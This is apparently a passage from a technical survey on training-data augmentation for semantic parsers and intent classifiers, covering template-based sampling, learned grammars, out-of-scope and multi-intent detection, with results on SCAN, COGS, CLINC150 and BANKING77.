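If the training set lacks structural variety, a developer should choose examples by structure. Oren, Herzig and Berant (2021), in *Finding needles in a haystack*, tested this on requests to a virtual assistant about restaurants, hotels, books, films, music and people. They had 1,619 requests in people's own words, each paired with a database query, and a pool of 5.8 million sentence-query pairs generated by a hand-written grammar.

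They reduced each query to a template by replacing its specific contents with general labels. "Hotels that allow pets" and "books in ebook format" share a template because both filter a table by one property. The human-written requests covered 33 templates, and the pool covered 251. The test used 20 templates that appeared in neither.

A random sample from the pool mostly repeats its commonest templates. Oren and colleagues therefore chose a template T with probability

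q(T) = p(T)^α / Σ_T′ p(T′)^α

where p(T) is the template's share of the pool, and then picked one of its examples at random. With α = 1 this is ordinary random sampling, and with α = 0 every template is equally likely. If one template makes up 99% of a pool and another 1%, setting α to 0.5 gives them 91% and 9% of the sample.

They trained a pretrained model on the sample, then on the human-written requests. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over 15 models for each sampled set.

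| Added examples | New templates | Familiar templates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 81.2 |
| 5,000 at random | 22.2 | 78.9 |
| 1,000,000 at random | 37.7 | 85.0 |
| 2,000 varied by template | 27.8 | 80.7 |
| 5,000 varied by template | 41.4 | 83.4 |
| 120,000 varied by template | 43.0 | 84.4 |

Five thousand varied examples did at least as well on new templates as a million random ones. Their 3.7-point lead over the million is only slightly larger than the standard deviation between models, but their 19-point lead over five thousand random examples is far too large to be chance. The added data never contained the test templates, so the model did not succeed by memorizing them. Oren and colleagues suggest that variety stops a model from treating parts that often occur together as a unit. If every training query that filters books by rating also filters them by length, the parser may learn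 to always produce both filters.

More than half of the answers were still wrong. In a small sample of errors from the model with 5,000 varied examples, none was a badly formed query. Over 90% came from a poor match between the request and the query, such as a missing filter. Varying the structure of the examples had apparently fixed the structural errors, but the model still often misinterpreted what people meant.

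### Learning the grammar from examples

A hand-written grammar takes effort, and its author may forget something. Qiu and colleagues had a program learn one from the training pairs. It starts with a separate rule for every pair and looks for shorter rules that can replace longer ones. Suppose it has these two rules, where X stands for any command:

- "jump" → JUMP
- "jump and X" → JUMP X

It can then add "X and Y" → X Y and delete the second rule, because the new rule and the first one together produce it. The search favours small grammars whose rules pair words and symbols that regularly occur together. For SCAN it ended with 20 rules.

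The program then estimates how likely each rule is in each context and samples 100,000 sentences with their meanings. Each rule builds the sentence and its meaning together, so no reverse model is needed. The table compares T5's results using this method with its results using GECA, an older method that swaps fragments which occur in the same context. The last column covers requests that combine two subjects, calendar events and a company's staff directory, when the training data contain only eight such requests.

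| Added examples | SCAN, length | COGS | GeoQuery, new patterns | GeoQuery, length | Calendar and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 89.8 | 84.8 | 41.8 | 34.7 |
| GECA | 10.5 | – | 82.8 | 45.8 | – |
| Learned grammar, learned probabilities | 99.2 | 99.5 | 89.3 | 67.8 | 51.6 |
| Learned grammar, equal probabilities | 42.0 | 91.4 | 88.0 | 51.5 | 63.1 |

The learned grammar helped on every test, but equal probabilities did worse than learned ones on the first four, which seems to contradict Yao and Koller's findings. Differences between the grammars probably explain this. Yao and Koller's GeoQuery grammar has separate symbols for rivers, cities and states, so it rules out many senseless combinations whatever the probabilities. The learned grammar has one symbol for every kind of phrase, and only its probabilities make it unlikely to put a date where a person belongs. For COGS,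 Qiu and colleagues also adjusted the learned probabilities to favour longer examples.

On the calendar and staff requests, equal probabilities worked best because they produced far more of the missing combined requests, about 17,800 in a sample of 100,000, compared with 1,100. So no setting is best everywhere. The sample has to contain many of the missing structures, and most of it has to make sense.

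The grammar could parse only 6.6% of the combined test requests, partly because it could not copy unfamiliar names and meeting titles. T5's accuracy on the rest still rose from 33.4% to 50.1%, so T5 learned something from the examples beyond the grammar. On requests about a single subject, accuracy fell slightly, from 84.7% to 83.5%. On CFQ, Qiu and colleagues could not learn a grammar with reasonable coverage.

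### Swapping words and phrases

Exchanging single words is simpler than writing or learning a grammar, but it rarely creates a new structure. Replacing "Texas" with "Ohio" in a question gives the same query with a different name. Louvan and Magnini's exchange of slot values has the same limit. In Oren and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on new templates was 19.7% with GECA's 1,342 new examples, about the same as without them.

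*SUBS* (Yang, Zhang and Yang, 2022) swaps larger pieces, exchanging whole branches of the trees that link a question to its query. In "the population of the largest state", it can replace "largest state" with "largest city in the smallest state in the USA", which produces a more deeply nested question. On GeoQuery, SUBS made 29,039 new examples by swapping pieces of about six words on average, while GECA made 804 by swapping pieces of about two words.

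For a network without pretraining, accuracy on new query patterns rose from 58% to 60% with GECA and to 79% with branch swapping. For BART, a pretrained model similar to T5, branch swapping raised accuracy only from 85% to 88%, or about eight test questions. BART improved only when the trees had been annotated with human help, and gained nothing from trees produced by a program alone.

### Nested requests and what the designer must know

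A flat list of one intent and its slots cannot represent a request nested inside another. In the flight request above, the customer identifies the flight by a meeting, so the assistant has to check the calendar before it can cancel the flight. The TOP and TOPv2 datasets represent such requests as trees, in which a slot can contain another intent. A message that lists several separate intents has a simpler structure.

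The calendar and staff data contain similar cases, such as "create an event with my manager", where the assistant must first find out who the manager is. The results on these data are the best evidence here for a working assistant, because people wrote the requests and the gain was large. With 32 combined requests in the training data instead of eight, the learned grammar still raised accuracy from 59.0% to 70.4%.

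The designer of a hand-written grammar must know in advance every action and detail that a request can express, and which ones can be nested inside which others. This is often realistic, since the software that carries out the expressions already defines these actions and details. The designer also needs a rough idea of how deeply customers nest their requests, as the results on nested clauses show, and a way to write believable sentences for structures that no customer has used yet. Exact frequencies matter less, since equal probabilities did almost as well as probabilities from the test data in most of Yao and Koller's tests.

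A learned grammar requires less work from the designer but can only recombine what the examples contain. Qiu and colleagues also supplied some starting rules and, for several datasets, a description of valid outputs. Neither kind of grammar can generate examples of an action it leaves out. If the airline's grammar cannot express a refund, it cannot generate a refund request, whatever probabilities are chosen.

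### Larger language models

Larger models still struggle with these tests after ordinary fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, both more than 30 times the size of the T5 model. On SCAN's length test, the models scored 11.9% and 18.4%, against 4.4% and 14.4% for T5 in the two earlier studies. On COGS, they scored 81.1% and 82.1%, lower than T5, but Fu and Liu used a longer notation with numbered variables. *Learning to Substitute Components for Compositional Generalization* (2025) suggests that the notation itself may be hard for open models.

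Fu and Liu then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight answers to each training question and receives a reward for good ones. This raised Llama's score on the length test to 23.4% at best and brought smaller gains elsewhere. When Llama could give ten answers to each question, at least one was right for 23.8% of questions before reinforcement learning and 24.4% after. The training mostly made Llama more likely to give a correct answer first, and hardly increased the number of questions it could answer at all.

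Breaking a request into steps may work better. Yao and Koller cite a prompting method from 2022 that divides a CFQ question into simpler ones and reached 95.0%, well above any of their T5 models. But in *CompoST*, Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025) got poor results from language models that turned questions into database queries, whether prompted or fine-tuned. The models had seen the parts of each question, such as "the spouse of Michelle Obama" and "the parent of Malia Obama", and had to combine them. F1 was 0.45 when the examples included parts with up to three quarters of the full query's links, 0.26 with up to half, and 0.09 with up to a quarter. Even with all the necessary parts in the prompt, F1 never exceeded 0.57.

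Models also struggle with deep nesting outside these tests. In *Structure-BiEval* (2026), which uses nested data like the structured messages that web services exchange, all models' scores dropped sharply beyond three levels of nesting. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 0.93 on simple data to 0.69 on nested data. The score of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, fell by 68%, while that of DeepSeek-V3.1 fell by about 24%. Madhusudan and colleagues had found that reasoning helped with questions about nested clauses, so it may help models understand nesting more than reproduce it. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may do much better.

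Choosing varied combinations still seems to help when training language models. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, arranged skills in a hierarchy and generated training data for the combinations that added the most information. Their models followed complex instructions better than models trained on data from other generation methods. The method resembles Oren and colleagues' sampling by template.

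A different solution is to build the rules into the parser. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) used a pretrained model only to assign each word a grammatical type, and fixed rules to combine the types. SLOG, an extension of COGS, has 17 kinds of new structure. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The results for T5, the first LLaMA model and AM-Parser (an older system with hand-written rules) date from 2023.

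| Structure | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Wei's parser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases, 3 levels | 93.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.1 |
| Prepositional phrases, 5–12 levels | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Clauses nested in the middle, 5–12 levels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 99.3 |
| Prepositional phrases on the subject | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 94.5 |
| All 17 kinds | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 90.7 |

T5 scored 88.2% on Yao and Koller's similar test of phrases attached to the subject, so its 0.8% here probably also reflects the notation or other details of the test. The advantage of fixed rules is much clearer on deeply nested sentences. But as with a hand-written grammar for augmentation, Wei had to choose types and rules that fit the structures in the test.

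Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, let a small network learn from data how to combine the types, and it scored 67.3%. In the two kinds of test where Wei grouped the sentences by exact structure, the network got either every sentence in a group right or every one wrong. It handled clauses attached to an object, as in "Emma chased the cat that ran", but failed on all 953 sentences with a clause attached directly to the main subject, as in "A cake that Liam found was investigated by the cat". In the training data, such clauses and phrases always came after the verb, so sentences with a clause before the verb would be the obvious examples to add.

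## Requests outside the label set and requests with several intents

A classifier without a refund intent cannot recognise a refund request. It divides all its probability among the K intents it has, even when the customer clearly asks for something else. Paraphrasing the existing training requests adds examples of those K intents but does not add an output for a new one.

Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents of CLINC150 equally between two imaginary apps. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the first app's requests scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, because it had no outputs for the second app's intents. Claude Haiku 4.5, with each app's list of intents in its prompt, scored 94.3% on the first and 93.9% on the second. To add an intent to RoBERTa, a developer has to add an output and train it on examples of that intent.

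### When a label changes its meaning

A redefined label is worse than a missing one, because some of the old training labels become wrong. Suppose the airline decides that its staff must handle date changes. "Change my booking to Friday" now belongs to the intent "speak to an agent", and "change a booking" covers only seats and meals. The training set still has 400 date-change requests labelled "change a booking", and the developer adds 100 recent ones labelled "speak to an agent".

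A classifier that matches these proportions gives the old label a probability of 400/500, or 0.8. If a program writes four paraphrases of each old request and copies its label, there are 2,000 wrong examples and 100 correct ones, and the probability rises to 0.95. Paraphrasing the new requests the same way only brings it back to 0.8.

The paraphrases may all be faithful to the originals and still inherit a wrong label, so the developer has to relabel the 400 old requests before augmenting them. A person or a language model has to read each one, because requests about seats and meals keep the old label and renaming the whole intent would mislabel them.

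### CLINC150 and its out-of-scope requests

Most intent datasets contain no unsupported requests. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced CLINC150 in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* to fill this gap. For each intent, it has 100 training, 20 validation and 30 test requests. It also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests, such as "how are my sports teams doing", of which 1,000 are for testing.

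Crowdworkers wrote both the supported and the unsupported requests, so the two are similar in style. Some unsupported requests were mistakes, written for a supported intent but not matching any. The rest came from prompts about other topics, and only about 69% of the responses to those prompts were out of scope.

Larson and colleagues compared three ways of rejecting requests. The first adds a 151st intent for all unsupported requests. The second rejects a request when the classifier's highest probability falls below a threshold. The third chooses an intent only if a separate classifier has first labelled the request as in scope. The table gives BERT's accuracy on known intents and its recall on out-of-scope requests, which is the percentage of those requests it rejected.

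| Method | Known intents | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|
| 151st intent, 100 out-of-scope examples | 96.9 | 40.3 |
| 151st intent, 250 out-of-scope examples | 96.7 | 59.2 |
| Threshold | 96.2 | 52.3 |
| Separate classifier, 250 out-of-scope and 1,000 known examples | 94.4 | 46.5 |
| Separate classifier, with 14,750 Wikipedia sentences and all known examples | 96.0 | 40.4 |

Adding 150 real out-of-scope requests, about 1% of the training set, raised recall by 19 points and lowered accuracy on known intents by 0.2 points. Adding nearly a hundred times as many Wikipedia sentences did not have this effect. Those sentences look nothing like requests to an assistant, so BERT could probably recognise them by their style without learning which requests are unsupported. The chatbot toolkit Rasa had the highest recall of any system, 66.0%, but its accuracy on known intents was only 90.9%.

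Rodrigues and Vas repeated the test in 2026 with the same 250 out-of-scope training examples. Haiku received no examples.

| System | Known intents | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 90.7 | 36.4 | 51.7 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 96.0 | 58.1 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 89.2 | 85.6 | 85.0 |

RoBERTa's recall is about the same as BERT's in 2019. Haiku rejects far more unsupported requests, but it also makes more mistakes on supported ones. From these figures, RoBERTa makes fewer mistakes overall when less than about a fifth of the traffic is out of scope. But the two kinds of mistake aren't equally serious. Larson and colleagues point out that accepting an unsupported request produces a completely wrong response, while rejecting a supported one only makes the customer try again.

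A long list of intents makes it harder for language models to reject out-of-scope requests. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) found that out-of-scope detection worsened as the list grew and as each intent became broader, and that longer lists hurt detection more than they hurt accuracy on known intents. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, shortening the list improved detection for every language model on the hospital-robot conversations, but not on a second dataset.

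### Making out-of-scope examples

Real unsupported requests are scarce before an assistant launches. Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, made substitutes from the known requests. A program mixes the vectors h_a and h_b that BERT produces for two requests with different intents:

h_out = θ · h_a + (1 − θ) · h_b

One method mixes examples of two known intents, using a weight θ drawn at random between 0 and 1, and labels the mixture out of scope. A mixture of a cancellation and a baggage question, for example, lies between the two intents and corresponds to no actual sentence. Training on such points teaches the classifier to keep each known intent in a compact region and reject what lies between those regions.

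Zhan and colleagues also added ordinary sentences from SQuAD and from Yelp and IMDb reviews. They then trained a classifier with K + 1 outputs, so they needed no threshold. For the test, they kept 25% or 75% of CLINC150's intents as known and treated the rest as out of scope, along with the 1,200 requests already labelled that way. The table gives results in per cent, averaged over ten runs. The last row is calculated from the make-up of the test sets.

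| Added examples | Accuracy, 25% known | Out-of-scope F1, 25% known | Accuracy, 75% known | Out-of-scope F1, 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8 | – | 57.4 | – |
| Sentences from other datasets | 37.6 | 36.9 | 69.6 | 48.3 |
| Mixtures | 82.0 | 87.8 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Both | 88.4 | 92.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |
| (Rejecting every request) | 80 | 89 | 41 | 58 |

With 25% of intents known, four fifths of the test requests are out of scope, so a classifier that rejected everything would have an F1 of about 89. The high scores in that column are therefore less impressive than they look. With 75% known, the mixtures clearly help, while sentences from other datasets help little on their own, much like the Wikipedia sentences in Larson and colleagues' experiment.

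Zhan and colleagues normally used four mixtures for each known request. When they used fifty on BANKING77, accuracy dropped sharply, perhaps because some mixtures fell inside the region of a known intent. If θ is uniform, a fifth of all mixtures are at least 90% one real request, yet they are labelled out-of-scope.

*Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (Zawbaa, Rashwan and colleagues, 2024) also combined synthetic examples with sentences from other datasets. It reports F1 improvements over earlier methods of up to 24% for unknown intents on BANKING77 and up to 16% for known ones.

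A language model can write out-of-scope examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) trained detectors on such examples, without any real out-of-scope data, and the detectors beat the baselines across nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. For the airline, a developer could ask for requests that passengers might make but the four intents do not cover, such as "can my dog sit with me". These examples match the style of real requests better than Wikipedia text does. The developer still has to check the output, because the model may write requests that the assistant does support. People writing out-of-scope requests for CLINC150 made that mistake in about 31% of their attempts.

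### Unfamiliar requests near known intents

A question about sports should be easier for a bank's assistant to reject than one about a banking service the bank does not offer. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests and found only four related to banking. To test requests near the known intents, they removed similar intents from the banking part of CLINC150 and 27 randomly chosen intents from the 77 in BANKING77.

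The table shows RoBERTa's results, in per cent, with five training examples per known intent and a confidence threshold. Precision is the share of rejected requests that were out of scope.

| Known intents and test | Known accuracy | Out-of-scope recall | Out-of-scope precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 banking, near requests | 83.8 | 78.4 | 78.6 |
| CLINC150 banking, far requests | 83.8 | 97.0 | 92.9 |
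| BANKING77, near requests | 43.0 | 83.1 | 46.3 |
| BANKING77, far requests | 62.1 | 93.9 | 68.7 |

On BANKING77, catching 83% of the near requests meant misclassifying or rejecting more than half of the supported ones. Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold separately for near and far requests. A working assistant uses one threshold for both, so it may do worse.

Shared words explain only part of the problem. When Zhang and colleagues hid the words that confusable intents had in common, RoBERTa still made most of the same mistakes. For example, with words such as "pay" and "bill" hidden, it classified a question about what day to pay a water bill as a request for the bill balance, with a confidence of 0.84. Training on the full dataset instead of five examples per intent made RoBERTa more confident about requests that resembled known intents but should have been rejected. Paraphrasing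 known requests could have the same effect, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

Zhan and colleagues' results on BANKING77 give some idea of how much synthetic examples help, because the held-out intents in that dataset are all about banking too. The table shows out-of-scope F1 when 75% of the intents are known.

| Method | CLINC150 | BANKING77 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 57.8 | 23.9 |
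| Best method without synthetic examples | 83.1 | 56.9 |
| Mixtures and sentences from other datasets | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| (Rejecting every request) | 58 | 40 |

Synthetic examples improved on the best alternative by three to four points on both datasets. They did not close the gap between the datasets, though part of that gap exists because fewer of the BANKING77 test requests are out of scope. To recognise out-of-scope requests that resemble known intents, the classifier has to learn the exact boundary between services. Real rejected requests can show this boundary, while a random mixture of two known intents does so only by chance.

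### Two intents in one message

The request "Cancel my Denver flight and tell me the baggage allowance for Boston" has two correct labels. CLINC150 can't be used to test classifiers on such requests, because each of its requests has a single intent. The dataset's page, *oos eval*, leaves requests with several intents to future work. Each example in MixATIS and MixSNIPS, two common datasets for multi-intent classification, consists of up to three requests from ATIS or SNIPS, joined with words such as "and".

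Joining requests in this way also provides training data, since both parts already have intent labels. But a standard classifier cannot use both labels. Suppose it gives the two correct intents a score of 4 each and two others −3 each. Softmax probabilities sum to 1, so each correct intent gets just under 0.5. Picking the highest one drops the other intent, and a rejection threshold of 0.7 excludes the whole message as out of scope.

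The developer therefore has to replace the softmax with a separate yes-or-no decision for each intent:

p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−z_k))

The same scores now give 0.98 for each correct intent and 0.05 for each of the others. Training adds up a separate loss for each intent, with y_k = 1 for every intent present and 0 for the rest:

L = −Σ_k [y_k · ln p_k + (1 − y_k) · ln(1 − p_k)]

The assistant accepts every intent whose probability exceeds a threshold, and can reject the message when none does. Keeping the softmax and creating a label for each pair of intents would be impractical for a large assistant, because 150 intents form 11,175 pairs.

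Requests made by joining two single-intent requests are easier to classify than many natural ones, because each half is complete with its own details and the word "and" usually marks the boundary. A classifier trained on them may learn to predict two intents for any request containing "and", even "flights to Boston and Denver", which has only one. To prevent this, the training set needs single-intent requests that contain "and".

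Customers also leave out words and make one request depend on another. "Move my Denver flight to Friday, or cancel it if that costs more than $50" contains two intents, but carrying out both would be a serious mistake. A list of intents cannot represent the condition, or one request nested inside another.

ATIS itself contains requests that combine intents more naturally. Its compound label "flight+airfare" applies when a customer asks for flights and their prices together, usually with one set of cities for both. Joining a flight request to a separate price request would repeat the cities or introduce different ones. A model that decides on each intent separately could predict combinations that are not among ATIS's labels, so the scoring would have to allow them.

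Mixing vectors to create out-of-scope examples may conflict with joining requests to create examples with several intents. The vector of a message with two intents could lie between those intents, where Zhan and colleagues' method trains the classifier to reject messages. A developer who uses both methods should test whether the classifier wrongly rejects messages with two intents.

### Mixed and disguised prompts

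Chen, Yang and Hayou tested whether classifiers that need no training handle ambiguous prompts better. Their VecStat method runs a prompt through a language model and records the mean and variance of each internal feature across the words. It then picks the class whose example prompts have the most similar statistics. NormStat keeps only the overall size of the features at each word. Both methods compute the class statistics from labelled examples without adjusting any weights.

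For comparison, they trained small networks on the same model's features, either averaged over the words or taken from the last word. They then built prompts from known proportions of mathematics and code, and measured how far the predicted probability of mathematics was from its actual share. With Qwen3-1.7B, VecStat's typical error was 0.12 when the code came first and 0.09 when the mathematics came first. The trained networks' errors ranged from 0.18 to 0.27, and NormStat's were 0.22 and 0.21.

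VecStat therefore gives a useful warning that a prompt is mixed, but it does not identify the two requests. The share of the text given to a request is also a poor guide to what a customer wants, since a long complaint about a delay may end with three words asking for a refund.

In another test, GPT-4o disguised 500 mathematics problems as programming tasks. A light disguise only added some programming vocabulary, while the heaviest turned the problem into a bug report. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and its first column is an average over seven subfields of mathematics. All rows except RoBERTa's use features from Qwen3-32B.

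| Method | Subfields of mathematics | Ordinary code prompts | Light disguise | Medium disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network, average features | 78.7 | 100.0 | 11.7 | 0.4 |
| Trained network, last word | 74.1 | 100.0 | 61.6 | 0.9 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 77.2 | 100.0 | 10.6 | 5.6 |
| VecStat | 56.7 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 30.3 |
| NormStat | 35.1 | 24.6 | 92.3 | 80.7 |

The trained classifiers were much better at telling algebra from geometry and other subfields, but programming vocabulary easily misled them. NormStat's high scores on disguised problems are less convincing because every correct answer in that test is "mathematics", and NormStat failed to recognise three quarters of the ordinary code prompts as code. VecStat's advantage is more credible because it recognised nearly all of those code prompts.

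No method in the table classified more than 0.2% of the bug reports correctly, while GPT-5 got 64% right when asked directly. Llama-3.2-1B was an exception to the general pattern. With that model, the network trained on the last word did better than either training-free method, scoring 95.7% under light disguise and 86.8% under medium disguise. Chen, Yang and Hayou did not add disguised problems to the training data, so augmentation might improve the trained classifiers.

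### Thresholds, new labels and recent traffic

A developer can add a rejection threshold without retraining the classifier. The threshold works best for requests far from every known intent. It doesn't help when a label has been redefined, because the classifier still gives the old answer with high confidence.

More elaborate thresholds use distance. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, divided the training requests of each intent into two clusters and drew a boundary around each one at radius

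r = μ + λ · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances from the cluster's centre. They reject a request that falls outside every boundary. On BANKING77 with 75% of intents known, this raised out-of-scope F1 to 86.5, compared with 69.4 for the best older method. But F1 on known intents was 70.3 instead of 85.9, and overall accuracy was about three points lower.

The boundaries may be part of the reason. Xu and colleagues used λ = 1 on BANKING77. If distances follow a normal distribution, this setting leaves about 16% of a cluster's training requests outside its boundary. A larger λ would bring more of them inside, along with more unsupported requests.

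An assistant that is uncertain about the intent can also ask the user a question. *Conformal Intent Classification and Clarification for Fast and Accurate Intent Recognition* (den Hengst and Altmeyer, 2024) turns a classifier's uncertainty into a short list of options, such as "Do you want to cancel your flight or change it?" The developer chooses how often the list must contain the right intent, for example 95% of the time. This guarantee depends on live requests resembling the ones used to set it up, so it may fail under distribution shift.

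Another option is to use a small classifier and send only the requests it is uncertain about to a language model. According to Rodrigues and Vas, *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* found that this kept most of the language model's accuracy at half the delay. The small classifier is often confident about unsupported requests that are close to a known intent, so these may not reach the language model.

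Rejected requests can show that many customers want the same unsupported service. If the company decides to offer it and adds a label, those requests provide the first real examples. Paraphrasing them or generating more then becomes useful, provided that the new intent's examples do not end up with a style of their own, a problem that Abbasiantaeb and colleagues demonstrated.

The resources needed to add a label depend on the classifier. A prompted model only needs the label added to its list. VecStat and NormStat need statistics for the new class only, while a trained network needs retraining on all the classes. Chen, Yang and Hayou estimate that for 1,000 classes with Qwen3-32B, storing the features for quick retraining would take about 20 gigabytes, compared with 1.7 megabytes for NormStat.

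Retraining on recent traffic can adapt a model to several changes at once, including new wording, a different mix of intents and an updated speech recogniser, but it still needs correct labels. Le and colleagues used an existing model to label live Alexa requests, which works while the intents stay the same. After the airline redefines "change a booking", its existing model would give new requests to change a date the old label, and the retrained model would learn the same mistake. People, or a language model given the new definitions, have to label the recent requests instead. The developer also has to relabel or remove the 400 old examples, or collect more than 400 new ones to outnumber them.
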